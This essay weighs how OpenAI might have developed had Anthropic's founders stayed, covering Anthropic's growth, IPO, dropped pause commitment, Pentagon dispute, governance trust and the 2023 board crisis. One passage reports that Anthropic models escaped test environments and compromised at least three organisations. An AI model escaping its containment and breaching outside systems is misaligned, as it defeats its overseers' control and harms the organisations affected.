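Leike would probably have resigned anyway. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders for some time, and he could have returned to DeepMind, his former employer. Without a company ready to give him a similar team, though, he might have stayed longer. Schulman's case is harder to judge because he was looking for a particular kind of work and Anthropic offered it. He stayed at Anthropic only about six months and is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, the start-up Murati founded after leaving OpenAI. That company did not yet exist when Schulman left OpenAI in August 2024, so without Anthropic he would more likely than not have stayed at least until Murati left that autumn.

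Anthropic had no obvious effect on the others' decisions. Sutskever started his own company, Safe Superintelligence, in 2024, when investors were eager to fund famous AI researchers. Brundage wanted to be independent of every AI company, and Achiam did not leave OpenAI.

Anthropic also affected OpenAI employees who never applied for a job there. In 2026 employees could warn that researchers would leave for a competitor with stricter views on safety, and executives had to take the warning seriously because researchers had done so before. A threat to leave for Google or Meta over safety would have been less convincing. Without Anthropic, OpenAI's staff could still have threatened to start their own company, as the Amodeis did, but that is much harder for an ordinary researcher than changing jobs.

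People have also moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. Korbak worked at Anthropic before joining OpenAI and brought alignment research experience with him. If Anthropic had not been founded, he might have joined OpenAI earlier, as might many of the safety researchers Anthropic has hired since 2021. OpenAI would then have had a much larger safety staff, with fewer other places to work.

A larger safety staff would have helped most when employees acted together, as they did over Leading the Future. But they would have had less leverage from threatening to leave, and OpenAI's executives have responded to such threats since 2017. While the Amodeis remained in charge of research, their support would probably have helped a safety researcher more than a job offer from a rival. If the Amodeis had later lost their posts, the researcher would have had neither their support nor the rival offer.

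## What Anthropic's own conduct shows

The safety leaders who stayed at OpenAI did not have the final say. Anthropic's founders have run their own company since 2021, so its record shows how they behave when Altman cannot overrule them. That record is better evidence of what they would have asked for at OpenAI than of whether they would have got it.

### From 50 people to the stock market

Amodei's written plan in 2021 was for Anthropic to be a safety laboratory of about 50 people. The company had 160 people by the summer of 2023, according to Long Yue. It had 5,300 by the end of September 2026, according to its stock market prospectus, which Nolan (2026) covered in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*.

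Revenue grew even faster. Anthropic took in $4.6 billion in all of 2025, as Stan (2026) notes in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Most of that came in the second quarter, when the company made its first operating profit, $974 million, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge, recorded because notes that convert into Anthropic shares became more valuable as the company's valuation rose.

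Anthropic went public on 19 November. Its shares, priced at $83, opened at $111.50, and the sale raised $81.3 billion, a record for an initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). For part of that day, investors valued the company at more than $2 trillion. Each co-founder owns about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). At the first day's closing price of about $97, each holding was worth roughly $23 billion. All seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity.

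This growth makes it hard to believe that the group would have kept OpenAI a small research laboratory. The original plan was for only 50 people, but the founders expected AGI to cost about $10 billion. They could have raised that much only by selling something or attracting very rich investors, and they eventually did both.

Long Yue writes that Daniela Amodei described Anthropic's growth as a disaster of success. She said it was frightening because the founders could lose it all, and that they also wondered whether they might accidentally be making things worse.

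### Investors and computing bills

Critics of Anthropic point to its dependence on large technology companies, which was one of the worries its founders had about OpenAI and Microsoft. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through online marketplaces owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Fried (2026) points out in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that all three companies also invest in Anthropic, supply its computing and compete with it.

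Amazon and Google hold Anthropic shares that carry no votes except where the law requires them, so Anthropic can argue that these investors have no control. But Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI either, and OpenAI's managers still had reason to please the company that supplied their computers.

Amodei has acknowledged this kind of influence. When Anthropic sought investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, he wrote that the prospect of more money later could give investors "some soft power". He planned to see how much Anthropic could raise without accepting conditions and to hold firm if investors asked for more. In 2017 he had considered Brockman's idea of selling AGI to governments close to treason. Selling shares is a much smaller concession than selling rights to AGI, but he seems to have become more flexible about where money came from once he had to raise it.

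Anthropic spread its dependence over several companies, while OpenAI relied on Microsoft alone for its cloud computing. Anthropic rents computers from SpaceX, for example, under a deal worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029 that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. If Amodei had been negotiating for OpenAI, he might have tried to avoid depending on one company, though in 2019 he would have had few other offers. By the time Anthropic needed billions, ChatGPT had made cloud companies eager to invest.

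Anthropic's computing contracts may limit its freedom more than its investors do. Its commitments came to $637 billion when it filed the prospectus, and they include minimum payments however much computing it uses. Many of its customers pay only for what they use and can stop. If Anthropic paused for a year, it would lose revenue and still owe much of the minimum payments. Competition gave the founders a reason to sign such contracts, but they still chose to sign them.

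### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the closest its founders came to the veto they had wanted at OpenAI. The policy sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on the levels biology laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic tested its models for abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If a model reached a higher level, the company had to have that level's protections in place before releasing it. It also promised to pause training if its models' abilities grew faster than it could build safeguards for them.

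A rule like this has an advantage over a veto because nobody has to win an argument in the middle of a launch, but the company can rewrite the rule. One critic has listed earlier changes that loosened the policy, including the removal of a promise to define the next safety level before training models at the current one. The critic also objected that Anthropic did not openly acknowledge some of these changes.

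In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It gave its reasoning in a statement that June, quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, which said that a meaningful slowdown would require several well-funded laboratories in different countries to stop under the same conditions. If there were a way to verify that the others had stopped, Anthropic wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause". The company argued in effect that if it paused alone, it would lose its position without making the world safer.

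Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, but it made the promise anyway. By 2026 it had far more to lose by pausing, and a pause had become easier to imagine. According to Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety*, the company said in June that Claude was writing 80 per cent of its code and that its models were increasingly able to design their successors.

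OpenAI's promises had followed a similar course. Microsoft accepted the clause on AGI in 2019, when few people expected it to matter, and the two companies weakened it as AGI came to seem closer. Anthropic's founders had complained that OpenAI's commitments would not survive commercial pressure, but one of Anthropic's own commitments did not survive it either. This is the strongest evidence in Anthropic's record that the founders would also have given way at OpenAI. But Anthropic gave way because of competitors, and OpenAI had fewer competitors in 2021 and 2022 than Anthropic had in 2026.

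### Which models Anthropic released

Anthropic had a chatbot months before ChatGPT and kept it for research. Some early backers thought this was a lasting policy. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, came away from talking to Amodei with the impression that Anthropic had committed not to push the frontier of AI capabilities. Another person who spoke to Amodei in October 2022 understood that the company would build the strongest models for safety research but sell only the second-best, waiting for someone else to go first.

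In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as an advance on existing models, and it has regularly released leading models since. Critics regard this as a broken promise. Some Anthropic employees have replied that the company never made an explicit commitment and at most described its strategy at the time. Anthropic had written in 2023 that too much caution could leave safety-minded researchers working with systems far behind the best. This argument justifies building strong models, but not necessarily selling them before competitors do.

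Whatever Amodei promised, OpenAI could not have followed a policy of waiting for another company to go first in 2022, because it was ahead. The same thinking would have meant holding back each new model until Google or Meta caught up. The group might have argued for that, as Amodei had argued for holding back GPT-3, but OpenAI would have given up much more than a start-up that was behind anyway.

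Anthropic held back another model, Claude Mythos Preview, from wide release in April 2026 and used it with partners to find and close security holes in software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. In an essay that June, Amodei wrote that Mythos Preview had shown that leading models posed very real risks to cybersecurity and could disrupt finance, critical infrastructure and national security.

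This closely resembles the staged release of GPT-2, which the same people had helped design seven years earlier. In both cases they worried about misuse, limited who could have the model and gave defenders time to prepare. But OpenAI wasn't selling anything when it delayed GPT-2, whereas Anthropic's business in April 2026 was selling access to models. The restriction may also have been good publicity, since it advertised how capable Anthropic's models were, and critics had said the same of GPT-2. Even so, the group clearly remained interested in staged release after it meant restricting what they could sell.

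Growth has also weakened the group's old habit of checking each customer. In 2020 OpenAI could still review every application built on GPT-3. Anthropic estimated in its prospectus that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who broke its rules. Some outside experts think much of that money came from distillation, in which a competitor sends a model an enormous number of questions and uses the answers to train its own. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone. A company that sells on this scale cannot inspect each customer as the policy team did in 2020, and OpenAI would have faced the same difficulty whoever ran its policy team.

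### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic most clearly accepted a loss in a dispute over how a customer could use its models. Early in 2026 the Trump administration wanted the company to remove limits on that use. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work. The two sides were still in court that October.

Before 2021, the group won no known dispute at OpenAI that would have cost the company existing revenue or an imminent investment. At Anthropic, its members controlled the company, and they refused a powerful customer and made an enemy of a government that could regulate them. Clark had once kept Kanye West out of the GPT-3 test on much the same principle, but refusing this customer was far more dangerous for the company.

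The decision was partly self-interested. Many employees had joined for the company's safety mission, and Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that staff could leave if they felt it wasn't living up to its values. Giving in to the Pentagon might therefore have hurt the company too. But the founders had hired those employees and advertised those values, so they had largely created the pressure to refuse.

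If the group had stayed at OpenAI, it would probably have objected to similar terms there. *Staying with a veto* might not have helped, because a veto over product releases does not cover what a customer does with a model already on sale. The group would have needed Altman's agreement or a rule written into the contract.

### Who can overrule the founders

In 2020 Amodei wanted formal limits on Altman's power, so it is revealing what limits he and his co-founders have accepted on their own. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. It also created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Under the structure set out in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), power is divided among several classes of shares:

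| Who holds the shares | What they can do |
|---|---|
| The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elect and remove a majority of the board |
| The seven co-founders, through one shared share | Cast 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors |
| Public shareholders, and the co-founders as ordinary investors | Share the remaining 49.9 per cent |
| Employees other than the co-founders | Vote on a few limited matters |
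| Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | Share in profits, without ordinary votes |

The trustees in October 2026 were Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. One of the five seats was empty. The co-founders hold a share jointly through a company, and that share disappears if the number of co-founders in the company stays below three for 90 days.

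The trust is a serious formal limit on Dario Amodei, because he answers to a board whose majority he does not choose. But the trust only picks directors, and its voting rights don't let it stop the release of a model. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely and, together with the employees, can overrule the trust. He thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The critic of the scaling policy, who wrote before the prospectus, also doubted that the trust would hold up under pressure.

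In its defense, Anthropic can point to its structure, which gives outside shareholders little chance of forcing the founders to put profit first. The company says it created the trust to help balance profit against its public purpose. These arrangements protect the mission if the founders can be trusted with it. In 2020 Altman could have made much the same case for himself, and Amodei did not accept it as a reason to leave him in control. Anthropic's founders seem to have wanted people they trusted to make OpenAI's decisions, and they were less demanding about formal checks when they were in charge themselves.

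### Calls to slow down

In June 2026, Amodei wrote that governments should have the legal power to block dangerous AI deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He had asked for this veto at OpenAI, and his proposal would give it to governments and extend it to all companies. Axios expected opponents to accuse Anthropic of using regulation to lock in its own dominance.

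Other critics have accused the company of the opposite, saying it worked to weaken a California safety bill and other strict proposals while presenting itself as a supporter of regulation. Amodei wrote in his June essay that Anthropic had concentrated on modest measures, such as requiring companies to disclose more, because those "felt like all that was possible" before the evidence of danger became undeniable.

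He went further on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that spending on safety research was no longer enough and that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, lists the three steps he proposed:

1. Every leading company gives independent evaluators permanent access, at the level of an employee, to check its safety practices and report incidents.
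2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards that limit how fast they advance.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, beginning with matters such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

Anthropic adopted the first step immediately and said the evaluators could publish without its approval. The same day, Altman promised outsiders similar access to OpenAI, so this may be an example of Amodei's "race to the top". If Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, they could have proposed the same access there, but no competitor would have offered it first.

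The other two steps depend on other people. Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not pace the frontier alone, that its central plan is to have AI build better AI, and that it will lose to its competitors if that plan fails. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation and described voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them.

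The essay of 12 September came five days after an embarrassing resignation. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that neither company was acting responsibly. Both, he wrote, were racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Few people have worked on the same job at both companies, so it matters that he saw so little difference. Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, agreed about the danger and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but admitted that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, as Newton (2026) reports in *The AI safety vibe shift*. (Newton's fiancé works at Anthropic.)

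Anthropic has had accidents like OpenAI's. Its models escaped from test environments and compromised at least three organisations, and the company hired METR to investigate, as OpenAI had done. The founders' presence did not prevent such failures at Anthropic, so it probably would not have prevented them at OpenAI either.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a different objection. Even if Amodei's concern is genuine, his company was winning the race he wanted everyone to slow, and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A leading company gains from a rule that keeps all competitors at the same speed.

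Anthropic had answered the charge of racing before Coxon and Karpf made it. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, it called its strategy "a calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier than to leave it to others. The argument is consistent, but it could excuse almost any speed, because the company can always say that someone less careful is close behind.

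### Preference and pressure

Anthropic might have behaved as it did because its founders wanted to, or because competitors left them little choice. The difference matters because competition would have been weaker at first if the group had stayed at OpenAI. One way to tell the two apart is to ask which way competition was pushing when Anthropic made each decision:

| Decision | What competition favoured | What the decision suggests |
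|---|---|---|
| Keep Claude private in 2022 | Launching first | The founders wanted to wait, at least before a race had begun |
| Build ever larger models | The same | Little by itself, but Amodei had argued for scale since 2017 |
| Drop the promise to pause in 2026 | The same | They would not fall behind to keep it |
| Restrict Claude Mythos in 2026 | Selling it widely | They would give up sales over a specific, serious danger |
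| Refuse the Pentagon's terms in 2026 | Accepting them | They would give up a customer over how it used their models |
| Call for everyone to slow down | Unclear, since a leader may gain | They wanted restraint if it applied to competitors too |

The best evidence of the group's preferences is the decisions it made against competitive pressure. It was willing to give up money to prevent particular harms or, in 2022, to avoid starting a race. Its enthusiasm for larger models was also a preference, because the group already had it at OpenAI, before Anthropic had any competitors.

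The promise to pause is harder to classify. Former employees told Nolan's publication, Fortune, that intense competition from OpenAI had strained Anthropic's mission. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes a January essay in which Amodei blamed money more generally. Because AI could earn trillions of dollars a year, it was "very difficult for human civilization to impose any restraints on it at all". Competition and potential profit grew together between 2023 and 2026, so Anthropic's record cannot show which did more to change the founders' minds. If it was mainly potential profit, they would have been tempted at OpenAI as well.

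Anthropic's founders would probably have been more cautious at OpenAI in 2021 and 2022 than they were at Anthropic. OpenAI was ahead then and could have waited a few months without losing its lead, whereas Anthropic had to show investors that it could catch up. The excuse that someone else would go first was also weaker, since Google was still holding back. By 2024, competition from Google, Meta and others would have given OpenAI much the same reason to hurry as it gave Anthropic, so Anthropic's behaviour from then on is a better guide to what the founders would have done at OpenAI.

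In other ways, Anthropic's conduct may make its founders look more cautious than they would have been at OpenAI. Anthropic markets itself partly on safety, and restraint helps it attract researchers and distinguish its products from OpenAI's. The founders would have had less to gain from seeming more careful than OpenAI if they had still been executives there. They would also have worked with many people who wanted to build products and see them used, whereas Anthropic's staff joined a company that promised caution and complain when it falls short.

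Control makes the biggest difference. At Anthropic, Amodei could decide to keep Claude private or refuse the Pentagon. At OpenAI he would have had to persuade Altman, who feared a race less and was more interested in launching. Anthropic's conduct therefore fits the *change of chief executive* scenario best. An OpenAI under Amodei would probably have grown into a huge business, restricted a few dangerous models, turned down some customers and abandoned promises that became too hard to keep.

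In *staying with a veto*, the group could have imposed something like the Mythos restrictions, because they concern releases. It could not have used the veto to change how much OpenAI spent on computing, and Anthropic's own spending suggests it would not have wanted to. In *staying on existing terms*, the group would have had the same preferences but could only have advised Altman. The group would most likely have pressed OpenAI to test models for longer and to keep the most dangerous ones from the public, while its own researchers kept building the next model as fast as they could.

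## Whether the board crisis of November 2023 would have happened

OpenAI's directors fired Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. Over the weekend they discussed replacing him with Amodei, but Altman had his job back less than five days after the firing. This was the closest OpenAI has come to the *change of chief executive* scenario. The founding of Anthropic contributed to the crisis because it led Karnofsky to leave the board and caused a new dispute among the remaining directors. But most of the evidence against Altman came from Sutskever and Murati, who had both stayed in 2020 and been at odds with the Amodeis.

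### The complaints against Altman

By autumn 2023 the board had six members, of whom three, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, worked at OpenAI. The others were D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University. Sutskever had been considering removing Altman for at least a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), which covered his testimony in Musk's lawsuit. He had waited because he thought most directors were too friendly with Altman.

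The three outside directors asked him for evidence. He wrote a 52-page memo about Altman and another about Brockman, and sent them as disappearing messages because he feared they would leak. *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (2026), a New Yorker article by Farrow and Marantz, describes about 70 pages of Slack messages, personnel documents and commentary. Some of the images were taken with a phone, apparently to keep them off company devices. The memo on Altman begins with a list of his alleged habits, and the first is "Lying".

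Most of the screenshots came from Murati. She later testified that Altman was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Sutskever had a similar complaint, because Altman had promised both him and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, that they could direct OpenAI's research. In *OpenAI #12*, a commentary on an excerpt from Hagey's book about Altman, Mowshowitz writes that Sutskever began looking for a way to replace Altman at that point.

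*‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) lists six incidents that McCauley agreed in a deposition had contributed to the firing. Several involved the safety board that OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft to review new models before release. The last column of the table below is an estimate of how much each incident depended on the departure of Anthropic's founders.

| Subject | What the directors objected to | If the group had stayed |
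|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Altman did not tell them before the launch | Might not have arisen, because OpenAI would have had less reason to rush |
| Changes to GPT-4 | Altman said the safety board had approved three; Toner found it had approved one | Less likely, because Daniela Amodei oversaw safety and could have corrected him |
| Test in India | Microsoft released an early GPT-4 without the required review, and Altman did not tell them | The test might still have happened, but they would probably have heard sooner |
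| GPT-4 Turbo | Altman told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers saw no need for a safety review; the head lawyer denied it | Less likely, for the same reason as the changes to GPT-4 |
| Toner's seat | Altman said McCauley wanted Toner to leave the board; McCauley had said no such thing | The quarrel began with a paper praising Anthropic, so it would not have taken this form |
| A new director | Altman delayed the appointment of an AI safety expert | Little change |

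The directors also had a complaint that was unrelated to the Amodeis. They had discovered that Altman owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, although he sat on the board as a member with no financial interest in the company. D'Angelo began asking about the fund after other guests at a dinner questioned him about its structure. Altman said his ownership was temporary and for tax reasons.

The evidence was uneven. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* reports that Murati said under oath that Altman's statement about the lawyers was untrue. But Sutskever had relied on her for much of the memo and had not spoken to most of the other people it named. In his October 2025 deposition, he said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge was. Field and Lopatto (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, cite Toner's testimony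 that the directors did not hear from Altman or Brockman before deciding and did not examine either man's personnel file. Altman has attributed the criticism to his tendency to avoid conflict, especially early in his career.

Altman's allies offered another explanation. Chris Lehane, who advised him on communications that weekend, called the firing a coup by "effective altruists", a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible and often worry that AI could cause a catastrophe. If Lehane was right, the crisis was partly a continuation of the 2020 split. Hao's *Gods and Demons* suggests a possible link between the two. After the split, more and more people who worried about an AI catastrophe came to see Altman in the worst possible light, because they thought he had turned their safety research into commercial products.

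Mowshowitz calls Lehane's story false and thinks the directors acted because of ordinary misconduct by a chief executive. The evidence came from Murati, who had clashed with Daniela Amodei over safety, and Sutskever, one of the men Dario Amodei had not wanted in charge. This supports Mowshowitz's account, since both could conclude that Altman had misled them without sharing the Amodeis' view of the world. Safety still mattered, since three of the six incidents concerned reviews of new models, but the directors objected largely because they could not believe what Altman told them about those reviews.

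### Why the directors took him back

The directors made Murati interim chief executive without telling her why they had fired Altman. Much of their evidence had come from her, and Mowshowitz thinks they kept quiet largely to protect her. Employees therefore heard almost nothing about the memos. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that Murati decided she could not trust the board's process and that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Toner said Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind" (quoted in Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*).

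Altman, meanwhile, was at his house in San Francisco organising his return, with lawyers in a home office and investors and advisers on the phone. He told Farrow and Marantz that he was on calls for more than 12 hours a day. Fortune (2023) reported that by Sunday OpenAI's investors, Murati and other executives were pressing for his reinstatement. The directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, an outsider, but the unrest continued.

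Three things made the staff's resistance very hard to withstand:

- **The letter.** More than 750 employees threatened to resign, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. Particle News puts the number at roughly 738. The totals probably differ because people went on signing. OpenAI had about 770 employees, so nearly everyone signed, including Sutskever.
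- **Microsoft's offer.** Microsoft proposed to take Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them into a new subsidiary. Nadella testified that he wanted to stop them from founding a competitor and to "hang onto the band that created all this technology". Because Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's models and owned the computers, the staff could have continued much of their work there.
- **The employees' shares.** OpenAI was about to let staff sell shares to outside investors at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. A collapse would have ended the sale.

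While Microsoft was discussing the offer, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, estimated that buying out the employees' equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's shares. The $25 billion averages more than $30 million for each of 770 people, although some had far more than others. Money does not explain everyone's behaviour, since Sutskever had about $4 billion in shares and voted to fire Altman anyway. He said he changed his mind because he thought OpenAI would be destroyed.

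He also recalled a meeting at which executives told the directors that destroying the company would be inconsistent with its mission, and Toner answered that it could be consistent. She had a point, since the nonprofit's duty was to humanity rather than to the survival of its subsidiary. But her answer could hardly have reassured employees, and Sutskever himself thought that destroying the company at that moment was "definitely" not consistent with the mission.

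Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats, and only D'Angelo remained. The departing directors insisted on an outside investigation of Altman. Two new directors would oversee it, the former Facebook executive Bret Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers. Both joined after close conversations with Altman, and McCauley had worried that Taylor would defer to Altman. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt either man's independence, but Mowshowitz thinks the investigation was mostly for show, partly because OpenAI never released a report on it.

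### How Toner came to replace Karnofsky

Karnofsky joined the board in 2017, when Open Philanthropy, the foundation he ran, donated $30 million to OpenAI. He resigned in autumn 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic. Loeber, in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, could not find the exact date, but OpenAI's website stopped listing him between October and November. If the Amodeis had stayed, Karnofsky would not have had that reason to leave.

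OpenAI (2021) announced Toner's appointment on 8 September. She had once worked for Open Philanthropy, and Loeber infers that Karnofsky chose her as his successor. A reader of Loeber's essay added that Open Philanthropy's right to a seat had expired after three years, so Karnofsky may have recommended her but could not have forced OpenAI to accept her. Toner therefore probably got her seat because Anthropic was founded.

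Karnofsky might well have voted the same way as Toner in 2023. He had opposed Altman before, over the creation of the capped-profit company. Farrow and Marantz report that notes from the time record him voting against it, although OpenAI's minutes list him as abstaining and the company says several employees remember an abstention. If the Amodeis had stayed at OpenAI, he would have had a different conflict of interest, because he would have been voting on whether to fire his wife's boss.

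The vote depended more on three other departures in 2023. The last column assumes that a decision needed a simple majority of all the directors:

| Date | Change | Directors | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2020 | | 8 | 5 |
| May 2021 | Will Hurd, a former congressman, joins | 9 | 5 |
| Autumn 2021 | Toner has joined and Karnofsky leaves | 9 | 5 |
| January 2023 | Hoffman leaves | 8 | 5 |
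| March 2023 | Zilis leaves | 7 | 4 |
| July 2023 | Hurd leaves | 6 | 4 |

Until March 2023, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo would have needed a fifth vote to remove Altman. Loeber thinks the firing would have been less likely if even one of the three departed directors had stayed. The four would still have had a majority on a board of seven, but another director who opposed the firing could have warned Altman or persuaded someone to wait.

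None of these exits is clearly connected to Anthropic. Hoffman cited conflicts with his investments, and he had co-founded Inflection, another AI company, in 2022. Zilis, the mother of several of Musk's children, left after Musk began attacking OpenAI in public. Hurd ran for president. The seats stayed empty because the remaining board members could not agree on replacements. They considered four AI safety researchers, including Christiano, the former head of OpenAI's alignment team, while Altman generally proposed people with start-up experience. All this could have happened even if the Amodeis had stayed.

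### The quarrels over Anthropic

In October 2023 Toner and her co-authors published an academic paper comparing the two companies. They wrote that Anthropic had kept Claude from the public to "avoid stoking the flames of AI hype", and that this reason no longer applied once ChatGPT was out. According to *Who is Helen Toner the Australian woman ousted from the board*, Altman complained by email about the paper's criticism of OpenAI and praise of Anthropic. Toner defended the paper as an analysis of the challenges in developing AI. Altman considered it damaging for a director to criticise the company in public.

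Altman had some reason to be annoyed. Sutskever also thought the paper close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point supported asking Toner to leave. Altman then told Sutskever that McCauley agreed Toner should go, which McCauley denied. Toner later said that Altman had been lying to other directors to push her out while they were already discussing his future (Fortune, 2024). Altman might have persuaded the board to replace her if he had not misrepresented McCauley's opinion.

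Anthropic had come up in an earlier dispute about the board. In April 2023 Altman proposed removing D'Angelo, whose company ran Poe, which gave users access to several companies' chatbots. The directors had agreed that this sort of business was acceptable, so Toner persuaded Altman to talk to D'Angelo first. She later learned that Altman had raised only one objection to Poe with D'Angelo, which was its use of Anthropic's models. Toner thought that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove him because he had begun to supervise the company more actively.

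If she was right, Altman would have found another excuse to remove D'Angelo had Anthropic not existed. The same is partly true of Toner, who could have criticised the launch of ChatGPT even with no competitor to praise. But a comparison with people who had left Altman's company was bound to offend him more. When the paper appeared, Sutskever had already been considering Altman's removal for a year, so without the paper the firing would probably still have happened, but later.

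### The offer to Amodei

On the day after the firing, Toner told the other directors about a proposal to merge OpenAI with Anthropic and put Anthropic's leaders in charge. Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other. Palazzolo reported at the time that OpenAI's board had approached Anthropic, hoping the merger would persuade Dario Amodei to replace Altman. The directors then held a call with several of Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei.

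Sutskever recalled that the Amodeis' side was excited about the merger but concerned about practical obstacles, which he could not identify. He was very unhappy about the idea, but recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. According to Marketing AI Institute, she has publicly disputed his account. In her testimony, she called the merger "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". The talks ended almost immediately.

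If Microsoft still held its 2019 right to block mergers, it could have stopped Amodei from taking over OpenAI. Anthropic also had its own investors, employees and customers to consider, and nobody could have reconciled all those interests in a weekend while OpenAI's staff were threatening to leave.

If Amodei had still worked at OpenAI, the directors could have appointed him that Friday without a merger, and he would have known the models, the managers and Microsoft. This is the best reason to think that the group's presence could have changed the outcome. In reality, the directors had to choose between Murati, who soon wanted Altman back; an outsider whom few employees knew; and the head of a competitor.

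### Whether the group could have removed Altman sooner

The Amodeis could have given the directors more witnesses. Dario Amodei had kept notes on Altman for years and had written, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." Sutskever's memo depended heavily on one executive who was afraid of being identified. If several senior people had been willing to speak openly, the directors could have checked the complaints against each other and explained the firing to the staff.

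But some of the group may already have tried to remove Altman. Citing three sources, The New York Times reported in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, quoted by Willison, that Amodei and other researchers went to the board to push Altman out and left after they failed. The Amodeis had denied this when Altman accused them of plotting. The two accounts may differ partly over whether complaining to directors about a chief executive counts as trying to remove him. In any case, the complaints achieved nothing with the 2020 board.

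They would probably have achieved little in 2021 or 2022 either, because Altman still had enough friends on the board and the first of the incidents involving GPT-4 happened only in late 2022. Toner thought D'Angelo began taking his duties more seriously only after OpenAI showed the directors GPT-4 in summer 2022. An earlier confrontation was most feasible between March 2023, when four votes became a majority of the board, and November. The group's presence might have brought the crisis forward by several months, but probably not by years.

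Sutskever's vote is the main reason to doubt that the board would still have removed Altman. In his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of setting people against one another, citing as one example Amodei's demand to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. He faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting the demand, and thought Altman should have rejected it outright. If Amodei had stayed and been the likely successor, Sutskever might have preferred to keep Altman. Without Sutskever, the three outside directors would have been one vote short of a majority on the six-member board.

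The promise to Pachocki would also have been different. With Amodei as head of research, Sutskever would more likely have competed with him for control than with Pachocki, and might never have turned against Altman. A strong internal successor would have made Altman easier to replace, but could also have left the directors without the vote they needed to fire him.

### Whether the grievances would have arisen

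The crisis might also have been avoided because Altman would have had less opportunity to mislead people. Toner learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board being told little. If Amodei had won the right to report directly to the board, which he requested in 2020, the directors would have had another regular source of information. Altman would then have taken a greater risk in telling them that the safety board had approved something it had not.

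If the group had held a veto over releases, it would have needed to know which models had passed review. Altman and the safety team would then probably have argued over GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo before anything reached customers. This is less certain for the test in India, because Microsoft ran it. An employee told McCauley about the breach as she was leaving a board meeting, after Altman had briefed the directors for hours without mentioning it. A vice president for safety would have had a much better chance to raise it during the meeting.

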